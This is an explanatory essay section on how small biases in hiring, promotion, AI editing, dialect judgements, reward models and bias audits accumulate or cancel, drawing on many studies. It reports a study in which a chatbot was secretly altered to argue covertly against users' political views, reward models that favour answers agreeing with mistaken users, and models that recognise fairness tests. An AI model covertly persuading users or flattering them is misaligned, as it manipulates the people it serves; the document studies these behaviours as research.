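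In a simplified version, a woman gains 1 point for each success and loses 1 for each failure, while a man gains 1.03 and loses 0.97. After 100 projects, men are 3 points ahead on average, and luck has given the scores a standard deviation of 10 points. After 400 projects, the gap has quadrupled to 12 points but the standard deviation has only doubled to 20, so the effect of bias again grows faster than the effect of luck. Du and colleagues found that small biases in everyday projects did more damage across the company than a large bias in rare assignments, even though the rare assignments counted three times as much.

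Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, reran the 1996 simulation to find out what its result depends on. The result took decades of ordinary promotion cycles to appear. It also required a constant average gap between men's and women's ratings, an equal spread of ratings in both groups, and employees leaving at random and at a low, constant rate. When leaving depended more on performance, the bias had less effect. A higher rate of leaving also weakened the effect, presumably because people had less time to build up an advantage.

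Meldgin and colleagues found that a difference in the spread of ratings can often matter more than a difference in the average. The table shows why by comparing two cases with normally distributed ratings. In the first, women's ratings are 0.3 standard deviations lower on average than men's. In the second, the averages are equal but men's ratings have a 20% larger standard deviation. Thresholds are given as distances above the men's average, in standard deviations of women's ratings.

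| Threshold for promotion | Women's chance relative to men's, with lower average ratings | Women's chance relative to men's, with less varied ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 100% |
| 1 | 61% | 78% |
| 2 | 47% | 48% |
| 3 | 36% | 22% |

At the highest threshold, the difference in spread does more harm than the difference in averages. The table also shows that a fixed gap in ratings disadvantages women more as competition gets tougher, even within a single stage.

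Small biases in ratings may not explain the whole shortage of women at the top. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) extended the 1996 simulation, with two of the same researchers. Even with bias at 5%, the larger setting, women's share of upper management stayed above the researchers' target of 17%. When they added a division between line jobs, which run the business, and staff jobs, which support it, women made up only 5% to 10% of chief executives.

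A small bias can also matter in a single round of hiring. *Bias in Context*, by Hardy and colleagues, pooled recent experiments that varied both the sex and the qualifications of job candidates. Being a woman lowered a candidate's rating by 0.30 standard deviations, while better qualifications raised it by 1.61. If ratings follow a normal distribution and an employer hires the higher-rated of a man and a woman, the woman gets the job 42% of the time when the two are equally qualified. A better-qualified woman loses to a less qualified man 18% of the time, while a better-qualified man loses to a less qualified woman 9% of the time.

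Hardy and colleagues put their estimates into a much larger simulation of recruitment, where even seemingly trivial biases caused substantial discrimination and lost productivity. More accurate assessments changed the size of the effect but didn't remove it, and the remaining bias could undermine efforts to recruit more widely.

### Many employers, one model

If five employers each reject half of all applicants independently, all five will reject about 3% of applicants (0.5⁵). If they share a model that always gives a person the same answer, all five will reject 50%. The average applicant gets 2.5 acceptances in either case, but the shared model concentrates the rejections on the same people.

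A shared model also preserves a small bias between groups. Suppose each of five screeners rejects 54% of one group and 50% of another. If the screeners are independent, 4.6% of the first group and 3.1% of the second are rejected by all five, a gap of 1.5 points. With a shared model, the gap is the full 4 points.

Employers whose models share only some components may also reject the same people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divided how often every model failed the same person by how often this would happen by chance. In the example of five employers, the ratio would be 16 (50% divided by 3.1%). In their experiments, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended heavily on how developers adapted it.

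A shared algorithm can make hiring worse overall even when it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm's ranking, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it made its own ranking instead, it could often hire its own first choice, who is likely to be better.

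Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires, calculated with the Mallows model, one of the ranking models Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor (0.5 for the firms and 0.46 for the algorithm).

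| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. They then hire people worth 1.236 on average, compared with 1.241 without it, a loss of under half a percent. A much more accurate algorithm would more than make up for this loss. The theorem shows that such a loss is possible, but not that it is common or large.

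The pymetrics data give some idea of how often the same people are rejected everywhere they apply. The models rejected about 42% of applications. If they had done so independently and at the same rate for every job, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all of them, but 10% were. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues allowed for differences between jobs and still found that more people were rejected everywhere than chance would produce. However, only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people, and 84% of applicants applied to just one.

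The researchers found no such excess in an earlier experiment, in which another team sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. They suggest that reliance on a single vendor may explain the difference. But that team deliberately made its applicants equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Someone unsuited to a type of job will get rejections even from employers who judge independently. The researchers had no measure of real applicants' quality, so they couldn't tell how many of the complete rejections were deserved.

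The shared vendor didn't shut anyone out completely. The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But people don't apply for every job. An applicant choosing among jobs they might plausibly have considered would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

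### Models that learn from their own output

As with OpenAI's goblins, a skew can grow when developers train a model on an earlier model's text. If each generation enlarges a 10-point skew by a tenth, the skew reaches 16 points after five generations and 26 after ten. Human text can hold it back. Suppose half of each generation's training text comes from people and keeps the original skew. The skew in the training text then follows

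next skew = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1.1 × current skew,

which settles at about 11 points.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether gender bias grows when a model trains only on its own text. They trained a small model, with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 real professional biographies. They then had it write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the cycle five times. In one version, the model completed real biographies from their opening words, and in another, it wrote new ones after seeing three real examples.

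After each round, the researchers gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose between two possible jobs for each person. The gap score in the table measures how much the model's success rate differed between men and women in the same job. The table also gives the model's score on a general knowledge test, on which random guessing would score about 25%.

| Round | Gap, completed biographies | Knowledge test | Gap, biographies written from examples | Knowledge test |
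|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the model visibly deteriorates. The first round fits this well, since the gap widened while the knowledge score barely changed. The later rounds fit it less clearly. When the model completed real biographies, the gap kept growing overall, but the model also lost much of its knowledge. When it wrote from examples, the gap peaked in round two and then fell almost to its starting level, but by then the model did no better than guessing on the knowledge test.

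The researchers point out that the model kept getting better at predicting its training text. But the model had written that text itself from the first round on, so the improvement may only mean that the text had become easier to predict. Other measures of bias disagreed with each other. In the version with completed biographies, one doubled, while the model's preference for stereotyped sentences about gender on CrowS-Pairs fell from 57.8% to 55.6%.

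In a further test, the researchers restarted from an earlier version of the model each round, so that only the synthetic text carried over. With completed biographies, the gap was 17.5 after one round and 17.9 after five, so most of the increase came in the first round and didn't compound. Training on synthetic text can evidently increase bias, but bias grew steadily, as in the arithmetic, in only some of the runs. The experiment covered just one small model and one kind of text. Proskurina and colleagues cite other research in which keeping enough human text prevented or reduced the general decline in quality. Keeping human text might also limit the growth of bias.

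### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Some of the strongest evidence against steady accumulation comes from an experiment on a common worry, that a chatbot could gradually change its users' political views without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot built for the study. After four weeks, they secretly changed it for some participants so that, for the next eight weeks, it argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

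The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, opinion shifted by 1 percentage point after the covert argument and by 21 after the open conversation. The 1-point shift could easily be zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), although a more sensitive measure based on three questions did detect a small effect.

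One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. But the rarity of mentions doesn't explain everything, because even for people who did receive a covert argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot the most chances had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose topics gave it the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no clear build-up over time.

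The effects may have faded between conversations. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall effect. Velez and colleagues warn that this comparison may not be causal, because what people talked about determined who was in the group. Users also rated the altered chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

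The contrast between 1 and 21 points somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. In an earlier test in the same study, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that took a favourable view of it. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations at first, but the effect had shrunk to 0.101 three weeks later. The researchers also deliberately restrained the covert chatbot, and they changed only its instructions, not its training. A company could push harder, although users would then be more likely to notice.

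A company that wanted to influence an election would push everyone the same way. The experiment's chatbot argued against basic income with its supporters and for it with its opponents, so even a large effect would have partly cancelled out across the population. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a shift as small as the one they measured could matter in a close election. If a 1-point shift were real and all in one direction, it would change 100,000 votes among 10 million users. A slight slant could therefore matter if it reached enough people, even if repeating it had no further effect on each person.

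### What makes skews accumulate or cancel

Whether small biases add up depends mostly on their direction. If four of the eight stages put a person at a 3% disadvantage and the other four give a 3% advantage, the person keeps 0.97⁴ × 1.03⁴, or 99.6%, of the original chance. In practice, biases don't always point the same way. One of the biases in Du and colleagues' simulation rests partly on a well-known 2012 experiment in which science faculty rated a female applicant as less competent than an identical male one. Unsafe Science's *REVERSAL*, a blog post by one of the researchers who repeated that experiment, reports that three much larger versions all found a bias against men. Language models can be inconsistent too. GPT-4o-mini favoured women for interviews in one audit but estimated higher salaries for men in another.

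Opposite biases cancel only if they affect the same people. Bommasani and colleagues imagine a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. It could recommend equal numbers of men and women overall, but that wouldn't help a woman who wants to be a doctor. If a bias affects the same person at every stage, or at every employer, it also does more harm than if the same number of lost chances were spread across many people.

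Human review may correct less bias than employers hope. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose job candidates using biased AI recommendations. Even when the bias was severe, they followed the recommendations about 90% of the time. People would probably resist a slight bias even less, because it is harder to see. Bias in the experiment fell by 13% when participants first took a test meant to reveal their own unconscious associations.

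An algorithm that learns from biased human decisions can sometimes undo the bias. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that this depends on how inconsistent the human decisions were. If recruiters always reject a certain kind of candidate, an algorithm cannot learn how such people would have performed. If they occasionally accept some, it can learn that they do well. In a field experiment at a company hiring office workers, candidates chosen with the algorithm's help were 14% more likely to pass interviews and receive an offer. The gains came mainly from the kinds of candidates that people had judged in a biased but inconsistent way.

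In *An Agent-Based Simulation of How Promotion Biases Impact Corporate Gender Diversity*, removing all bias from promotions did not by itself restore gender balance in a company that had already become unequal. The imbalance could take decades to disappear, so even a complete correction may come too late for some people.

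## Whether style can be separated from bias

Anyone who dismisses a skew as a habit of style assumes that a text's form can change while its substance stays the same. Turning a paragraph into bullet points or replacing "start" with "commence" usually does leave the claims unchanged, but other changes are harder to classify. An editor might shorten "the drug seems to work" to "the drug works" to remove clutter, but a doctor could treat a patient differently depending on which version they read.

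Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that variation in expression is "not merely stylistic", because the way people write reflects their background and how they think. They cite evidence that text from language models reveals less about its author's characteristics. That evidence alone doesn't settle whether style can be separated from bias, since an edit can hide who wrote a text without changing its argument. But researchers can test whether a change of style alters what a text claims or how readers treat its author.

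### What models change when they edit

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 access to GPT-4o-mini, to use however they liked, and the other 45 wrote alone. Among those with access, 28 used little or none of the model's text, and 27 let it write much of the essay.

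These heavy users' essays were 68.9% more likely to take no side than essays by people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written alone were neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' would be. Essays written with the model also had half as many pronouns, because they drew less on personal experience. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as the people who wrote alone. Light users' essays resembled those written without a model.

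The experiment doesn't show that the model made people neutral. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model, and someone with no strong opinion about money may be more willing to let it write the essay. The groups were also small, and another language model judged which essays were neutral.

A second experiment avoids the problem of choice because the students had finished writing before the models were involved. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, then revised them after an expert commented. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku and compared the models' edits with the students' own revisions.

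They measured changes in meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that none of the students' essays occupied.

The researchers report that meaning shifted significantly even when they asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude's grammar edit removed the word "perhaps" and reversed the reason, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

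Most grammar edits seem to have had a much smaller effect than this. The table shows the size of the shift for two instructions, measured with the same embedding and without the expert's comments.

| Instruction | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the essay for grammar | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| Rewrite the essay at a similar length | 0.347 | 0.240 |

The second instruction, which the paper calls a minimal edit, tells the model to rewrite the essay, so the large shift is not surprising. Adding the expert's comments to the grammar instruction also roughly tripled the shift for both models when measured with another embedding. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so they conflicted with the instruction to fix the grammar.

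Embedding distance is also an imperfect proxy for meaning. Replacing slang with formal words can change the distance without changing any claim, and adding "not" can reverse a claim while barely changing the distance. The experiment shows that models edit more heavily than people do, and the self-driving car example shows that an edit can corrupt an argument. But the distances don't measure how much of the overall shift was in substance rather than style.

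Such changes could affect decisions in scientific peer review. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review that a detection program attributed entirely to a person and one attributed entirely to a model. According to the paper's abstract, the model-written reviews gave scores one point higher, but the averages in its results are 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of only 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

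The reviews differed more in what they discussed. Those written by models were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability, whereas human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticize a paper's clarity. An emphasis on reproducibility might pass for a habit of style in a single review, but the detector attributed a fifth of the conference's reviews to models, and at that scale it could change which research gets accepted. The comparison has the same weakness as the essay experiment, though, because reviewers who have a model write their reviews may already be more generous or less careful than others.

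### Whose style a writing assistant favours

When a tool pushes everyone towards one style, people who already write that way have less of their own style to lose. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Participants wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. For Indian participants, the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

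The suggestions made Indian and American essays more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 out of a maximum of 1. Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unassisted ones to see which group had moved. Indian essays moved towards unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays moved towards unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small, but the shift was nearly twice as large for Indian writers.

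Some of the difference was in content. An unassisted essay about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while an assisted one focused on family gatherings, happiness and warmth. The email task is a better test of style because its topic wasn't cultural. A simple classifier could tell Indian from American emails 82.9% of the time when they were written without suggestions, but only 60% of the time when they were written with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 53 unassisted and 65 assisted emails. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts for Indian and American writers.

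Both groups wrote faster with the tool, but Indian participants gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted. They also accepted more suggestions and edited them in slightly more of the tasks. Whether the pull towards American style is harmful depends partly on what the writer wants. An Indian employee writing to an American client may welcome American phrasing. But the participants hadn't asked for it, and autocomplete, unlike a chatbot, usually doesn't let people request another style.

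### Dialect as a cue to race

A model can also judge people by the style of their own writing. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. They gave twelve models, including GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", where the standard version has "I am".

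When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its strongest associations included "intelligent" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in African American English, they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". In hypothetical decisions, the models gave speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. Training with human feedback did not remove the prejudice, and it could widen the gap between these hidden associations and the positive ones the models stated openly. The researchers also considered whether the models were biased against every dialect, or against any departure from standard English, and concluded that neither explanation was adequate.

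Those models are now old, but later tests have found the same prejudice. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A name typical of Black Americans raised the rate at which models judged a person hireable by 3.1 percentage points on average, while writing in the dialect lowered it by 30.5 points. An audit that varied only names would have found a slight advantage and missed a penalty about ten times as large. The exact size of the dialect effect is uncertain because the test used only 15 short self-introductions, each written in both versions. However, the effect had the same direction in all 19 models.

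Törnberg also asked the models whether each text sounded professional, and the dialect reduced the rate of "yes" answers by 77.4 percentage points. This result is less clearly a bias, because the question is about style and American workplaces generally expect standard English. Törnberg argues that the dialect has its own consistent rules and that nothing in its grammar makes it less professional. The hireability gap is harder to excuse, unless the job involves writing standard English.

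The penalty can grow when a model compares people directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 tweets in the dialect and their standard English translations on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the dialect less favourably even when they saw one tweet at a time, and the gap widened when they saw both versions together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. Llama was one of the three models, but other versions of it did not consistently show this increase.

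Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. When the model was given one tweet at a time, the training narrowed the gap between the versions' ratings for about half of the twelve traits. When it was given both versions together, the gap narrowed for only four traits and widened for the other eight. A developer who tested the model only on single tweets could easily have overestimated how well the training worked.

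Dialect doesn't always lead to worse treatment. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open models refused more requests when users said they were Black. When the request was in African American English instead, refusals fell almost to zero, and the answers were slightly closer to a reference text from Wikipedia and less sanitized, especially about politics and religion. But every dialect request used the same wording, which began with "Yo" and asked for a "quick lil'" answer, so the models may have been responding to a casual tone as much as to a dialect.

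### Tone as a political slant

An answer can be factually correct and still favour one side by its tone. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from a question charged with liberal anger to one charged with conservative anger. A language model scores the answers for five kinds of bias:

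- dismissing the user's view, for example by putting their words in scare quotes
- amplifying the user's political stance with charged language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue on which several views are legitimate
- refusing to discuss a political question without good reason

OpenAI evidently doesn't treat style as separate from bias, since it counts scare quotes, which are only punctuation, and charged language, which is mostly word choice, as bias. It does try to draw a line by letting the model match the user's tone but not letting its reasoning, coverage or facts change with the slant of the question. But it also bans amplifying the user's stance, and whether a reply does that is a matter of degree. If someone writes angrily that the country is being invaded, a reply that acknowledges their worry matches the tone, while one that calls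 for the invasion to be stopped adopts the claim, and many replies will fall between the two.

OpenAI found little bias on neutral or slightly slanted questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. When a model showed bias, it usually expressed a personal opinion, covered one side more than the other or amplified the question's slant. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias.

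The grader was GPT-5 thinking, one of the models that did best on the test. If it misses a certain kind of slant when it writes, it may also miss it when it grades. Harrison (2025), however, writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics. This doesn't directly conflict with OpenAI's result, because the study came out before GPT-5 and people may perceive a slant that OpenAI's rubric doesn't cover. Anthropic's Paired Prompts method instead checks whether a model responds differently to matched political requests, which avoids having to decide how warm or cautious a single neutral answer should be.

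### Why a style preference is hard to remove

Some of these preferences may come from reward models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream white English. The models also often gave the African American Language texts lower scores. Such a preference also treats some people's English as better than others', even if a developer who trains a chatbot with the reward model thinks of it as a preference for polished prose.

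Developers have had some success in removing a taste for lists and bold text. A subtler style is harder to isolate, for reasons that Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, explore in five reward models. They first tried a simple repair. A reward model represents each answer internally as a vector. The researchers averaged the vectors of answers with an unwanted feature, such as extra length, and subtracted the average for answers without it. After scaling the result to length 1, they had a direction p that stood for the feature. They could then remove that direction from any answer's vector h:

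h(new) = h − (p · h) p.

This works well if the direction captures only the unwanted feature. Suppose a reward model represents answers with just two numbers, one for quality and one for formality. A direction for formality alone would be (0, 1), and removing it would not change the quality score. But if the formal examples were also better answers, the calculated direction p might be (0.6, 0.8). A good, informal answer with the vector (5, 0) has a product of 3 with p, so the repair subtracts (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4). This cuts the answer's quality score by more than a third, even though its formality score was already zero.

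The repair reduced biases about length, answer position and hedging without significantly harming overall accuracy. Hedging is both a style and a statement about how likely an answer is to be right. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The repair made the models penalize hedges less, especially on questions the models got wrong.

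The researchers could not reduce a reward model's preference for responses that agree with mistaken users without also reducing its preference for responses that agree with users who are right, or causing other problems. They classed preferences for a particular model's writing style as similarly difficult, because the signals depend on the prompt and are mixed up with content.

To detect such a preference, Fein and colleagues compared each answer's probability under one language model with its median probability under nine others. They then checked whether answers unusually typical of that model received higher or lower rewards. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how the answers ranked.

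Even these larger correlations could arise without bias. If one language model writes better answers than the others, answers typical of that model will tend to deserve higher scores. To rule this out, researchers would have to rewrite the same answers in different styles without changing their quality, which is hard when models alter the content as they edit.

Developers can also overcorrect. Several newer reward models were trained on data meant to remove a preference for long answers, and they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

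### When the form of the test changes the result

The format of an audit can also affect the result as much as the feature being tested. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients. They varied the names to signal race and gender, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people. None of their 36 planned comparisons between White people and other groups showed a statistically reliable difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

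On average, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on the rankings was 0.049. The difference could be due to chance, so order appears to have mattered about as much as race, and possibly more. An audit that always listed the White candidate first could therefore report a racial bias that was caused by the order of the candidates.

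When four applications were identical except for names signalling different races, the models ranked them as equal every time. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, which suggests that the ties were not deliberate tact about race. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models in an open question what such a request was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. To get informative rankings, the researchers had to disguise the comparison by mixing stronger and weaker applications, with each race appearing equally often at each level of quality.

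Side-by-side comparison increased bias in the dialect study but revealed none here, possibly because two versions of a tweet in different dialects look different, which gives a model a basis for ranking them, while two copies of one application give it no reason to prefer either. Vohra and Ravikiran note that their results may not apply to dialect.

To check whether their method could find a bias, they also planted disparities of known size in the rankings of emergency patients. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48. It estimated a planted 0.10 at 0.08, but with so much uncertainty that the true figure could have been zero, so the method could have missed small biases. In another check, rewording the instructions seemed to produce a gap of 0.32 against Black applicants, but they realized that they had put the two groups' names on different applications. After they corrected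 this error, the effect was 0.01.

### A practical test with reference letters

Together, these experiments suggest how to test whether a habit of style is also a bias. An auditor can vary the style while keeping the content the same, then vary the person while keeping the style the same, and check whether anyone's decision changes. If a decision involves a comparison, the auditor should repeat the comparison with the order swapped.

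Suppose managers at a company use a model to turn their notes about former employees into reference letters, and someone notices that the letters are warmer for some names. An auditor starts by giving the model identical notes under names from two groups, A and B, and finds that 60% of the letters for group A are warm, with phrases such as "a joy to work with", compared with 40% for group B. The model does write differently for the two groups, but the difference might not matter to anyone who reads the letters.

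The auditor next prepares a warm and a plain version of each letter. People, not another model, should check that both contain the same facts. The auditor then sends each version to recruiters under names from both groups, and the recruiters decide, one letter at a time, whether to offer an interview. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Name on the letter | Interviews with the plain version | Interviews with the warm version |
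|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 56% |
| Group B | 50% | 56% |

The rows are identical, so the recruiters are not biased by names, and a paired audit of the recruiters alone would find nothing wrong. But a warm letter raises the chance of an interview by 6 percentage points, and the model writes more warm letters for group A. With the model's letters, group A gets interviews 0.6 × 56 + 0.4 × 50 = 53.6% of the time, and group B gets them 0.4 × 56 + 0.6 × 50 = 52.4% of the time. The difference in letters therefore lowers group B's interview rate by 1.2 percentage points relative to group A's.

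The auditor would need about 14,000 letters per group to detect a gap of 1.2 points directly at the usual significance level, if each letter led to a separate decision. Measuring the two steps separately takes far fewer letters because each effect is larger. The auditor can also plant a known gap in the data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, to test whether the method detects it.

Some recruiters compare letters side by side, so the auditor should show them each pair of warm and plain letters in both orders. Suppose the warm letter wins 62% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 56%, which is 6 points above even. An auditor who always put the warm letter first would have reported a 12-point advantage, half of it due to the order.

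Even a careful test would leave several things unclear. "A joy to work with" is a warm phrase but also a claim about the employee, so the plain version may not contain quite the same facts. Warmth could also hurt a candidate if it replaces praise for their ability. Törnberg found that models rated people with Black-coded names as less warm but more hireable, so the two judgements don't always go together. A nursery and a law firm might react to the same letter in opposite ways, in which case the result would apply only to the recruiters tested.

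Names suggest more than race, so the auditor might find that the model treats two lists of names differently without knowing why. As with the caste-associated surnames, opposite gaps could cancel out in the average. Kondapally and colleagues deal with this by also averaging the size of each gap regardless of its direction, but random variation makes that figure positive even for an unbiased model. The auditor would need to run the same notes under the same name several times to learn how much the letters vary by chance.

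The hardest case is when a letter's warmth has no effect on who gets an interview. The letters would then pass a test based on decisions, but an employee from group B who saw both versions could still object to getting the colder one for the same work. Accuracy, one of the three tests that Waters and Honenberger propose, would not settle the complaint, because both letters might be true. The employee would have to appeal to fairness, and people disagree about whether a difference in tone is unfair when it keeps nobody from getting a job.
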